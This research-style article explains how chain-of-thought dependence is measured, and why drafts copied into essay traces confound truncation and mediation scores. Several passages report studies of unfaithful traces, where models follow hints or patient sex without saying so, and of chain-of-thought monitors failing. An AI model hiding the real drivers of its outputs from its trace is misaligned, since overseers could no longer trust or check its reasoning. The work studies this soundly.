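# Copying versus reasoning: what it means when a model's output depends on its chain of thought

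## Reasoning traces, drafts and dependence measures

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before its final output, which is what the user receives, such as an answer, an essay or a plan. To find out whether the trace affects the output, researchers often cut the trace short, put an error into it or replace it, and then check whether the output changes. A score based on this kind of test is called a dependence measure.

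Much of this work uses questions with short answers, where a changed answer is easy to spot. Results for essays and plans are harder to interpret because the trace may already contain a draft. If an essay changes a lot after researchers alter the trace, the model may have been using its reasoning, or it may only have lost the text it was about to copy. No published experiment appears to measure reasoning and copying separately for essays, so most of the evidence comes from short answers, lists, images and translations.

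### How a model writes its trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given its context, which consists of the user's request and all the tokens so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. This loop stays the same when the trace ends and the final output begins. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a format in which a pair of tags encloses the reasoning and the answer follows the closing tag. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, write the trace to an "analysis" channel and the answer to a "final" channel. OpenAI's guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs developers to drop the analysis text only in later turns, after the model has written the final message.

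When the model writes the first word of an essay, the whole trace is in its context. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as a prefix that conditions the answer. This prefix includes false starts, arithmetic, asides and any finished paragraphs. The model does not necessarily use every available passage, but no mechanism steers it towards the reasoning and away from the ready-made sentences.

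Outsiders often cannot read a model's reasoning trace. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's documentation for its hosted models, a trace may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. These tokens take up room in the context window while the model answers, but users can see only a summary of them. Tampering experiments therefore need a model whose trace the experimenter can read and rewrite, which in practice means an open-weight model or one that the experimenter's own company runs.

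### A trace for one essay

Suppose a user asks for a 300-word essay on whether a town should close its high street to cars. The trace might have four parts.

| Part of the trace | How it might read | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations | "Traders fear losing passing custom. Deliveries could come before ten. Some disabled visitors need to park close by. The bypass already takes the through traffic." | Reasons |
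| Choice of thesis | "With the bypass there, the traffic objection is weak. Argue for closure, with exemptions." | Reasons |
| Outline | "Open with the thesis, then safety, then the traders' worry and a reply, then exemptions." | Mostly reasons |
| Full draft | "Our high street is older than the car, and it would do well without it…" and so on for 300 words | Draft text |

Reasons are the parts of a trace where the model weighs considerations, calculates or decides. Draft text is wording that could appear in the final output with little or no change. The two sometimes overlap. An outline is a reason because it sets out what to include and in what order, but a phrase in it that could serve as a topic sentence is draft text.

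The example is invented, but its structure is plausible. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) includes a prompt for writing tasks that calls for content ideas, then a plan, then a draft after a marked separator at the end of the thinking. That draft is shorter than the finished piece.

Content copying is the reuse of draft text, or of a stated answer, in the final output, word for word or in paraphrase. Reasoning reliance means that the output's decisions change when the reasons change. The same output can show both. In the example, suppose the bypass led the model to choose closure, that choice shaped the draft, and the model then copied the draft. The essay is a copy, but it also depends on the reasons through the draft. A researcher would like to exclude the case where the essay depends on the draft but would have been the same whatever considerations came before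 it.

### The tests of 2023

The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, almost all of them at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model tuned as an assistant eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces were short by present standards, averaging four sentences. After each trace, the team prompted the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability of each option. They then ran four tests that altered the traces, each checking for one way a trace could mislead its reader.

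The truncation test, which they called early answering, tests for post-hoc reasoning, in which the model produces a trace after the conclusion is already certain. The team cut each trace after every sentence, from an empty trace to the complete text, and counted how often the model still gave its original answer. They summarized the results as an area over the curve, which is close to zero when even a badly shortened trace leads to the same answer. The area was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-scoring sets.

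Adding mistakes is a corruption test that checks for the same failure in a different way. A second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the original model continued the trace from there and answered. One question asked what share of a population owns four or more televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four. The error changed 24% to 20%. The model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The scores ranked the tasks in nearly the same order as truncation had, with AQuA again highest at 0.52 and ARC Easy lowest at 0.07.

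A longer context gives the model more computation before it answers, which might alone explain why traces improve accuracy. To test this, the team replaced the trace with filler tokens, using strings of dots up to the length of the longest trace for the question, and found that accuracy did not rise.

Paraphrasing tests whether the wording of the trace carries information that a human reader cannot see. Another model, without access to the question, reworded the opening sentences of the trace, and the original model continued from the reworded version. Accuracy stayed about the same.

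Lanham and colleagues explain in a footnote that they paraphrased only the beginning of the trace because the model almost always states its answer in the last steps, so paraphrasing the entire trace would trivially produce the same answer. A trace that ends with "the correct answer is choice (D)" lets the model copy the answer regardless of the quality of the earlier steps. A full draft at the end of an essay trace could let it copy 300 words in the same way, though this is an inference, since every task in the 2023 paper had a short answer.

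### Dependence and faithfulness

Lanham and colleagues, following earlier work, define faithfulness as the degree to which a trace "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Dependence requires only that changing the trace changes the output. An output can depend heavily on a trace that leaves out what really drove it, such as a hint in the prompt.

The tests in the 2023 paper are not "meant to be conclusive evidence" of faithfulness; each is meant to rule out one class of failure. The team had no independent view of the model's internal process and could not say whether their list of failures was complete. Nobody has found a way to get such a view since. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the internal reasoning is unobservable and relies on experts who labelled over 1,000 traces by visible signs such as skipped steps. *Reasoning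 in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) builds the distinction into its definition: a trace is faithful to the extent that the steps the model's predictions depend on are the steps the trace presents as support.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found a case where the model with more faithful traces depended on them less. They compared two models on science questions with a hint in the prompt, keeping only the questions on which the hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The researchers then blocked the answer's access to the trace and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. They moved less for Qwen3-8B, so a score based on removing the trace ranked it as the less faithful model. The result covers only one pair of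 models and one criterion of faithfulness, but it shows that a removal score can't be treated as a faithfulness score without further evidence.

In the best-known result of 2023, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a trace more often than a 175-billion-parameter one on seven of eight tasks, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to reason less faithfully. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) describes a 2024 replication by Bentham and colleagues, who corrected the score for each model's bias towards particular answer letters. The corrected score followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), so it may measure capability rather than faithfulness. The 2026 paper also found that dependence rises with model size on a task where a direct answer does no better than chance. Interpreting these scores therefore depends largely on whether the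 model could have done the task without the trace. Essays are an odd case by that standard, because a current model can write a competent essay about a high street without a trace, but it is unlikely to be the same essay it would have written with one.

### The truncation test as a formula

Lanham and colleagues counted changed answers. A finer version looks at how much less probable the original answer becomes, even if it remains the favourite. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, a method for training models to depend more on their traces, write the truncation score for step *i* as

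$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the steps of the full trace, and *a* is the answer the model gave after that trace. The first term is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to *a* given the question and the full trace. The second is the same quantity after the experimenter deletes step *i* and everything after it. A score of *s* therefore means that the cut makes the answer *e*ˢ times less likely. A score of zero means that the cut did not change the answer's probability, 2.3 means that it made the answer roughly ten times less likely, and a negative score means that it made the answer more likely.

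In the LIFT experiments, a Mistral-7B model tuned only for accuracy had an average score of 3.95 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and 0.21 on StrategyQA, which has true-or-false answers. These scores correspond to factors of about 52 and about 1.2. Swaroop and colleagues call the scores proxies for faithfulness that may not capture it fully.

Their main score comes from a corruption test in which they replace one step with an irrelevant fact from the same domain and let the model rewrite the rest of the trace. A "static" variant keeps the later steps unchanged. They point out that if the last step works out the answer, corrupting an earlier step has little measured effect in this variant. Truncation avoids that problem by deleting all the later steps too, but its score then reflects the combined effect of everything after the cut. In the essay trace, a cut just before the choice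 of thesis also removes the outline and the draft.

### When no single answer is correct

A researcher can easily tell whether a multiple-choice answer changed. Essays are harder to compare because two essays sampled from the same trace will seldom be identical, so the researcher has to read both texts in full and decide what counts as a difference.

One option is to keep the likelihood formula and let *a* be the entire essay. The model does not write anything new in this case. The experimenter feeds it the fixed essay token by token, under the full trace and again under the altered one, and adds up the log-probabilities:

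$$\log p(a \mid q, r) = \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid q, r, a_{<t})$$

where *a*ₜ is the essay's token number *t* and *a*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the essay's tokens before it. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores answers in this way and divides by their length, so that a long answer does not lose out merely for having more tokens. It also accepts several equivalent versions of the right answer and takes the best-scoring one. That works for a sum. Nobody could list the acceptable versions of an essay.

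The sum weights every token equally, however much it matters to the meaning. "The town should close the street" and "the town should not close the street" differ by one short word in an essay of perhaps 400 tokens, and a change from "shopkeepers" to "traders" could move the score just as much. In work on training, Xu and colleagues measured how likely a reference text becomes under different traces, for tasks such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper. Typically, the reasoning appreciably affected the likelihood of only about 2–3% of the reference tokens. In one example, the unweighted sum ranked a trace that gave up on the task above one that had identified the right revision. Much of the noise came from very improbable tokens, usually mismatches of style or formatting. Xu and colleagues scored a reference text rather than the model's own output, so the percentage may not carry over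 to a dependence test, but the tokens that respond to the reasoning should still be a small part of the total. Other training work still uses whole-text likelihood. *OPERA* (2026), for example, counts a step of self-reflection as productive if it raises the log-probability of a complete reference response.

Another option is to let the model write a new essay after the altered trace and measure its similarity to the original, either by the words they share or by the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. This score also depends heavily on wording, at least when it is based on shared words. Two essays that argue for closure can have hardly a sentence in common, and an essay will look almost unchanged if only its thesis is negated.

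The remaining option is a judge, usually another language model. According to *Grad2Reward* (2026), earlier work on open-ended tasks used judges to score whole responses. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites studies that found judges biased by the position, verbosity and length of what they read, and its remedy is to give the judge narrow yes-or-no tasks. In the high street example, the judge could be asked whether the essay favours closure. The comparison then becomes a decision-level measure, which scores a choice expressed in the output rather than its wording. Such a score detects the single "not" and ignores the change from "traders" to "shopkeepers". It also misses the loss of the exemption for disabled visitors if the essay still favours closure, unless the judge is asked to check for that too.

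## Why a copied draft raises the score

Deleting the whole trace for the high street essay removes both the reasons and the draft, so a researcher cannot tell from a single score which of them the model was using.

### The causal graph

Call the user's prompt Q, the reasons R, the draft D and the final output Y. A causal graph links these parts with arrows. An arrow means that a change in the earlier part could alter the later one even if nothing else changed. A model writes with all the preceding text in its context, so each part can affect every part that follows, which makes six arrows:

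- from the prompt: Q → R, Q → D and Q → Y
- from the reasons: R → D and R → Y
- from the draft: D → Y

In the essay example, R → D is active if the note about the bypass leads the model to draft an argument for closure. D → Y is active if the model copies that draft. R → Y is active if the model returns to its note about disabled visitors while writing the final essay and adds an exemption that the draft lacked. Q → D is active if the prompt would have led the model to draft an essay for closure whatever considerations it had listed.

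Real traces are often messier, with second thoughts after a draft and then another draft. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, AttriCoT, that can handle any number of parts. Wei and colleagues divide the prompt, trace and answer into units, remove one unit at a time, and record how the average log-probability per token of each later unit changes. A linear model turns these changes into a score for every pair of an earlier and a later unit. They point out that methods which score a step only by its effect on the final answer miss its effect on the steps in between. In an essay trace, such methods would miss the influence of the reasons on the draft. They tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic, so we don't know how well it would separate reasons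 from a draft.

### Splitting the truncation score

When the experimenter deletes the whole trace, the truncation score is the resulting fall in the output's log-probability, log *p*(Y | Q, R, D) − log *p*(Y | Q). Measuring the output once more, with the reasons in place and only the draft missing, splits the score into two terms:

$$\underbrace{\big[\log p(Y \mid Q,R,D) - \log p(Y \mid Q,R)\big]}_{\text{draft}} + \underbrace{\big[\log p(Y \mid Q,R) - \log p(Y \mid Q)\big]}_{\text{reasons}}$$

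The following figures are invented and assume a 400-token essay. They are in nats, the unit for log-probabilities that use the natural logarithm.

| Text before the essay | Log-probability of the essay | Average per token | Typical probability of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reasons and draft | −90 | −0.225 | 0.80 |
| Prompt and reasons | −800 | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| Prompt only | −840 | −2.1 | 0.12 |

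With the draft in its context, the model can easily predict most of the essay's words. Without the draft, the model would have to predict the same wording from a huge number of alternatives, and the reasons do little to narrow them down. The draft accounts for 710 of the score's 750 nats, or about 95%, and the reasons account for the other 40. A researcher who reported only the total might wrongly conclude that the essay depends heavily on reasoning.

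These shares depend on which part the experimenter removes first. Suppose the experimenter deletes the reasons, keeps the draft, and finds a log-probability of −92. The reasons now account for only 2 nats and the draft for 748, although the total is still 750. The shares change because the two parts overlap: both show that the essay will favour closure, mention the bypass and end with exemptions. The overlap accounts for 38 nats in this example, and it is counted towards whichever part the experimenter removes last.

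An ordinary truncation test cannot vary the order of removal, because it cuts from the end of the trace and the draft usually comes last. AttriCoT's default setting removes each unit alone and puts it back, so it would assign 2 nats to the reasons and 710 to the draft (before dividing by length), and the overlap would appear in neither score. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value from cooperative game theory does, gives 21 for the reasons and 729 for the draft. This divides the total fairly but doesn't establish causation.

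The reasons raise the essay's score by 40 nats when the model has no draft, and by 2 nats when it already has one. Neither figure measures how much the reasons influence the draft itself. To measure that, the experimenter would have to score the draft instead of the essay, with and without the reasons before it. If the essay is almost a copy of the draft, the result should also be near 40 nats.

Reasons in a trace sometimes help predict the output more when the draft is also there. For example, a trace for an essay might contain two complete drafts and then the note "the second one is better". The note might raise the chance that the model copies the second draft from a half to nearly one, but without the drafts it doesn't help predict the essay's wording.

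### What a choice of thesis is worth

Even the 40 nats do not measure how much the reasons affected which side the model took. Suppose that without any reasons the model would argue for closure half the time and against it half the time, and that with them it always argues for closure. The probability of the essay's thesis then goes from 0.5 to 1, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the log-probability of the essay, less than a thousandth of the 750-nat score. Halving the probability of one unimportant word, from 0.8 to 0.4, would change the score by the same amount.

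A less likely thesis adds only a little more. If the model would have argued for closure only once in a hundred essays, the decision accounts for 4.6 nats. Most of the 40 nats must therefore come from other features that an essay can reuse from a draft, such as the order of the points, the choice of examples and the wording. In contrast, a decision-level measure shows the share of essays that favour closure rising from 50% to 100%, the largest increase possible from that starting point.

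Xu and colleagues found that few tokens in a long reference text respond to the reasoning, and they worked out how quickly averaging dilutes the signal from those tokens. For a small set of responsive tokens in a text of *t* tokens, the standardized signal shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t* if the noise in the tokens is independent, and to 1/*t* if it is positively correlated. Making a text four times as long would leave half the signal in the first case and a quarter in the second. To counter this, they give more weight to tokens whose probability varies most from one sampled trace to another. That may work less well when each trace contains its own draft, since the tokens that vary most could be those that appear in one draft and not in the others.

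Another option is to ignore the size of a change. *OPERA* gives a step of self-reflection the same reward for any increase, however small, so that the model cannot profit from random fluctuations. Under a rule like this, a step that settles the thesis would count as much as one that writes out 300 words, but the count still wouldn't show which step contained reasons.

### Changing the reasons with and without a new draft

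Deleting a passage shows how much it helps to predict the output, but to find out whether the reasons determine a decision, the experimenter has to change their content. Let R′ be an edited version of the reasons in which the town has no bypass and all the through traffic uses the high street. Let *T*(Y) be 1 if the essay favours closure and 0 otherwise, and let E be the average over many sampled essays.

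The experimenter can edit the reasons and leave the old draft where it is. This gives the effect with the draft held fixed:

$$\text{E}[T(Y) \mid Q,R,D] - \text{E}[T(Y) \mid Q,R',D]$$

Or the experimenter can delete the old draft and let the model write a new one, D′, after the edited reasons. This gives the effect with the draft rewritten:

$$\text{E}[T(Y) \mid Q,R,D] - \text{E}[T(Y) \mid Q,R',D']$$

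Drafts also vary by chance, so a fair comparison would average over several drafts written after each version of the reasons.

In another invented case, suppose every essay written from the original trace favours closure. With edited reasons and the old draft, 95% still do. With edited reasons and a new draft, only 30% do. Editing the reasons therefore lowers the share by 5 percentage points when the draft is held fixed and by 70 when it is rewritten, so the reasons largely determine the thesis, almost entirely through the draft. An experimenter who only held the draft fixed would have concluded that the reasons hardly mattered.

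If both effects are close to zero, at least the edited reasons do not affect the thesis. A large effect with the draft held fixed means that the model overrides its own draft when the reasons point the other way, which would be strong evidence of reasoning reliance. The lack of a large effect would be only weak evidence against it, because a model that has already put its conclusions into a draft has little need to use the reasons again.

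Reasoning reliance, as defined for the high street example, includes influence through the draft. The comparison with a rewritten draft therefore matches the definition, while the comparison that holds the draft fixed measures only the influence along R → Y.

### Mediation analysis with the whole trace as one part

The distinction between direct and indirect effects comes from mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference. An indirect effect passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to chains of thought, treating the question as the cause, the answer as the outcome, and the entire chain as the mediator.

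They used GPT-4 to produce a slightly different version of each question and removed poor ones by hand. One original question asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version replaced Vulcan with Neptune. Each question had its own chain. The chain for Vulcan explained that the two gods represent different elements, while the chain for Neptune explained that both are gods of the sea. Paul and colleagues then mixed the pieces:

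- For the indirect effect, the model saw the original question with the chain written for the altered question.
- For the direct effect, it saw the altered question with the chain written for the original.

In both cases, the effect was the drop in accuracy compared with when the question and chain matched. A large indirect effect means the answer follows the chain, and a large direct effect means it follows the question.

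On StrategyQA, the set of true-or-false questions that includes the Poseidon example, GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 40.0 percentage points and a direct effect of 22.2, while ChatGPT had 15.3 and 9.1. On GSM8K, the arithmetic set, ChatGPT had the larger indirect effect, 56.3 points compared with 21.0 for GPT-4. When Paul and colleagues gave other models chains that GPT-4 had written, the indirect effect on GSM8K ranged from 1.4 to 62.6 points. They concluded that models do not reliably use their intermediate steps.

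For essays, the difficulty lies in treating the chain as a single mediator. A writing trace offers three routes from the prompt to the output:

| Route | What it means | Does it involve the reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Q → R → Y | The final essay follows the reasons directly | Yes |
| Q → R → D → Y | The reasons shape the draft and the model copies it | Yes |
| Q → D → Y | The prompt shapes the draft without the reasons and the model copies it | No |

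Replacing the whole trace changes all three routes at once. The indirect effect would be large if the essay followed the considerations, and just as large if the model ignored them and copied the draft. Even a short chain can have this problem. Paul and colleagues noticed that rationales for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer, and that small models trained on them in the standard way learned to copy it.

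Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used the same kind of analysis to study hints. They added a hint to each question, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion on the answer, and studied cases where the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in its trace. The direct effect was the increase in the suggested answer's probability when they added the hint but kept the trace written without it. The indirect effect was the increase when they left the hint out but inserted the trace the model had written after seeing it. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, so a trace can pass on the influence of a hint it never mentions. But this design also swaps the whole trace. Zaman and Srivastava observed that models sometimes state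 an answer within the trace, so copying that answer could account for part of the indirect effect.

### Three kinds of essay trace

The high street essay could have come from any of three traces. In the first, the model weighs the considerations, decides on closure, drafts an essay for closure and copies the draft. In the second, the model lists the same considerations but drafts an essay for closure because the prompt alone would have led it to, and then copies the draft. In the third, the model writes the final essay directly from its reasons, without a draft. The table extends the invented figures to all three.

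| Trace | Truncation score for the whole trace | Share from the draft | Share from the reasons | Would different reasons change the thesis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft based on the reasons, then copied | 750 | 710 | 40 | Yes, through the draft |
| Draft ignores the reasons, then copied | 750 | 750 | 0 | No |
| No draft | 40 | – | 40 | Yes, directly |

The ordinary score is 750 nats for both traces with a draft, although the reasons matter in only one of them. The score is far lower for the trace without a draft, where the reasons guide the essay. Ranking the three traces by this score would put one whose reasons had no effect well above one whose reasons determined the thesis.

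In practice, splitting the score would show a much less clear gap than the one here, where the reasons contribute 40 nats in one copied essay and nothing in the other. A draft that ignores the reasons will still mention traders, deliveries and parking, because any essay on the subject would. Reasons that mention those things will make the essay's words a little more probable even if they had no influence on its argument. A more reliable sign is whether new reasons followed by a new draft lead to a different thesis.

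Copying is not in itself a sign of unfaithfulness. The model copies in the same way in both traces that contain a draft, but the traces differ in whether the reasons led to the draft. When they did, the trace accurately shows how the model produced the essay, including that it wrote the essay out twice. The trace is misleading when the reasons appear to support a decision they had no part in.

### A working tool or an explanation

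Whether the idle reasons in the second trace are a problem depends on what we want from a trace. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes treating the trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about the model's reasoning. METR expects the trace to be most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. A draft fits this description well, and copying from it is an ordinary way to use a scratchpad.

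METR tested the idea with mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. Each problem came with a clue to the answer, so a correct solution showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues were plain statements, while others had to be deciphered, such as a note from a software project that gave the answer as the length of a string plus 4,002. Among 21,272 responses where the clue was too complex to use without a reasoning trace, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor acknowledged the clue. The results were much worse under a stricter standard that required the model to mention the clue. METR also had to use a prompt it calls rather unnatural to get the models to rely on the clues often enough.

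The result is reassuring for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning, but choosing a side on a high street closure is probably not one of them. A model may need the trace to polish 300 words and still be able to choose a thesis before writing any of the trace. If so, METR's argument gives no assurance that the considerations listed in the trace influenced the choice.

The blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) objects to the tests themselves. It argues that they check whether the answer is a function of the trace alone, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to reflect the model's thinking. It is not necessary because the same thinking could produce both the trace and the answer, so the trace could be accurate even if removing it left the answer unchanged. It is not sufficient because a trace could influence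 the answer through a hidden message that no reader would notice. The first point also applies to the draft that ignores the listed reasons. If the model's internal processing produced both the considerations and the draft, the considerations might describe that processing correctly even though editing them would change nothing.

The post also compares corruption tests to a machine that takes over a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and lets go just before they have to name the main language of Paris. "French" is the true answer, but the test counts it as unfaithful. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment by Paul and colleagues, GPT-4 treated the substituted steps as wrong and continued with correct ones, which lowered its indirect effect. An experimenter who holds a draft fixed under contradictory reasons puts the model in a comparable position. But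 an essay on closing a street has no correct thesis to fall back on, so the model might be more inclined to follow whichever text is closest to finished.

People who want a trace to explain the output have a different concern. Knowing that the model copied a draft doesn't tell a councillor why it recommended closure. If the model chose closure because the user mentioned owning a bicycle shop, and the trace covers only traffic, the councillor learns the wrong reason. Zaman and Srivastava take an intermediate view and argue that leaving out an influence may make a trace incomplete without making it unfaithful. They sampled 128 traces per question and, from those that led to the suggested answer, estimated the chance that at least one in a set of 16 would mention the professor's hint. That chance was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for two other small models. Larger sets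 made little difference for hints in the form of metadata or marked options, so chance doesn't explain why traces omit those hints.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, examined both sides of the dispute in the same models. They started from the view that a useful trace should steer the model towards the right answer and not omit key reasons for it. They compared three kinds of model on multiple-choice questions about common sense, analytical reasoning and graduate-level science. Three models were instruction-tuned, two had further reinforcement learning for reasoning, and three were "distilled", meaning they had learned from the written traces of a stronger reasoning model.

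To measure influence, the team stopped the trace after each step, asked for an answer, and recorded the probability of the option the model eventually chose. They also compared the model's answer before any trace with its answer after the full trace. To measure faithfulness, they added a cue, either a professor's opinion or an answer field in metadata, that pointed to a random option. When the answer switched to match the cue, another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the trace acknowledged using it.

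| Type of model | Answers that changed after the trace | Faithfulness scores across models, cues and two question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | 0.00–0.11 |
| Trained for reasoning | 24% | 0.33–0.72 |
| Distilled | 65% | 0.00–0.51 |

Instruction-tuned models and those trained for reasoning changed their answers about equally often, but their faithfulness scores did not overlap. The distilled models changed their answers most often, and their scores ranged from zero to about a half. The step-by-step probabilities showed the same mismatch between influence and faithfulness. In two distilled models, traces that never acknowledged the cue often gradually raised the probability of the suggested answer. In the models trained for reasoning, that probability started high and stayed fairly flat, even when the trace credited the cue. A trace can therefore influence an answer without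 explaining it, and the reverse can also happen.

Without a trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 19% of the common-sense questions right, about what guessing among five options would achieve, compared with 86% after a trace. Many of the changed answers behind the high figure for distilled models therefore replaced guesses. The probability of the final answer also tended to jump near the end of the trace, often at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models needed the whole trace. It could also mean that the last step stated the answer and the model repeated it, which is the short-answer version of copying a draft. The study tested only multiple-choice questions, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues name long-form writing and planning as what to study next.

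Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that when a model could not reach the correct thyroid diagnosis without a trace, the patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of its correct responses. The traces almost never presented sex as a factor.

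## What writing traces contain and how much text is reused

The invented high street trace ends with a full draft, but nobody seems to have published how many real essay traces do, or how much of a draft the final essay repeats word for word. The same is probably true of plans and code, though this is less certain. *From Thinking to Output* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close, but it compares several models' traces and outputs with those of OpenAI's o1, not a trace with its own output. The available evidence is less direct and comes from training methods, studies that label the contents of traces, and a few cases where a draft or plan can be compared with the result.

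### How models learn to draft

Some models draft because their training examples contain drafts. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* describes one way to produce such examples. The researchers started with finished texts, including stories from an online writing forum and passages from public-domain books, and had the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write the thinking that might have led to each one. They used the resulting 20,000 traces to train DeepWriter, an 8-billion-parameter model.

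The traces went through a search before training. Qwen proposed rewrites of one passage at a time, and the search kept whichever version gave the finished text the lowest perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, z) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here *x* is the request, *z* is the trace, and *y* is the finished text of *T* tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty. For the invented high street essay, the perplexity would be 8.2 with the prompt alone, 7.4 with the reasons added, and 1.25 with the draft as well.

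The search therefore tends to select traces that make the output easy to predict, and such traces also raise a truncation score. Pasting the finished text into the trace would be the easiest way to do this, so the prompts include instructions against it. The first prompt, which suggests an outline or draft for longer pieces, includes two statements, partly in capitals, that the model will not copy the solution. The prompt for rewriting a passage specifies that a draft should be "neither too vague nor a direct copy". These instructions discourage verbatim reuse, but a draft that makes the same points in similar words would still lower the output's perplexity.

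Refining the traces by search improved the trained model. When the researchers trained on the original traces instead, scores fell on all nine of their writing measures, for example from 72.20 to 66.72 on academic and engineering tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether the refined traces helped because their plans were better or because their drafts were closer to the finished text.

The reasons in these training traces were written after the finished text they appear to explain, so they could not have influenced it. DeepWriter learned from these examples, but it writes its own trace first, so its reasons can influence the text that follows.

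In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a complete first answer inside each training trace. One model wrote an answer and a second model criticised it. The first model then reworded the criticism as its own second thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and wrote a new version. The researchers kept a revision only if its score improved, and allowed at most three rounds. The finished trace contains the initial thinking, the entire first answer and the reflections, and the last revised answer becomes the final output.

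Training on these examples encourages a model to reuse the draft, but also to change it where a reflection calls for it. Liu and colleagues annotated one example for illustration, a plan for a shopping centre's eighth anniversary. The draft scheduled a celebrity meet-and-greet from 14:00 to 16:00 and a light show from 12:00 to 20:00 on the same day in the same plaza. The reflection pointed out the clash, and the revised plan moved the light show to 18:00. Another reflection raised the fee for each guest from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. Both changes matter to the event's organisers, but neither alters many words.

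Liu and colleagues also had a model check whether reflections were worthwhile. A reflection passed only if it found a real problem and proposed a fix that suited the marking criteria, and if the final answer carried out the fix. The score on WritingBench, a collection of more than 1,200 writing tasks, was 0.586 after training on the examples and 0.805 after reinforcement learning that rewarded such reflections. Because the score combines all three conditions, it doesn't show how many proposed fixes reached the final text.

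### Planning with little checking

Before building these examples, Liu and colleagues examined the traces that existing models wrote. They gave writing tasks from WritingBench and mathematics problems from MATH500 to models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label passages of the traces with five patterns taken from earlier work:

| Pattern | What the model does |
|---|---|
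| Answer verification | Checks an intermediate or final result |
| Backtracking | Notices an error or dead end and changes course |
| Subgoal setting | Breaks the task into smaller parts |
| Backward chaining | Works back from the desired result |
| Summarization | Takes stock of what is done and what remains |

Subgoal setting was the most common pattern in the writing traces, while verification and backtracking were "largely absent". On the mathematics problems, both were crucial to reaching correct answers.

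Thinking also improved writing scores very little. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a trace, scored 71.2 on WritingBench without one and 71.8 with one. On AIME 25, a set of competition mathematics problems, adding a trace raised its score from 20.9 to 67.3.

If a model plans an essay but seldom checks or reconsiders, its reasoning before the draft probably settles the essay's order and coverage more than it tests the thesis. The high street trace would then contain an outline and a list of points, but little sign that the traders' worries could have changed the recommendation. This is only an inference, and the small gain in quality is weaker evidence for it than it might seem, because competent essays for and against closure could get the same mark. A trace might therefore determine the thesis without affecting the score.

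The five labels also suit mathematics better than argument, and none is meant for weighing considerations, choosing a thesis or writing draft text. A passage that balances disabled access against safety might be labelled as subgoal setting or get no label. Claude assigned the labels, and its errors could differ between essays and equations. Elsewhere in the study, three human experts reviewed quality scores given by three other models and agreed with 90.3% of them, but they did not review these labels.

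*COIG-Writer* (2025), which presents a dataset of Chinese creative writing, sorted models' behaviour during generation into normal writing, deep reasoning, self-exploration and self-reflection, which is closer to what is needed here. In Chinese, models without the paper's special training mostly did normal writing and very little deep reasoning. Some of that normal writing may be draft text, but the analysis doesn't track whether it appears in the finished piece.

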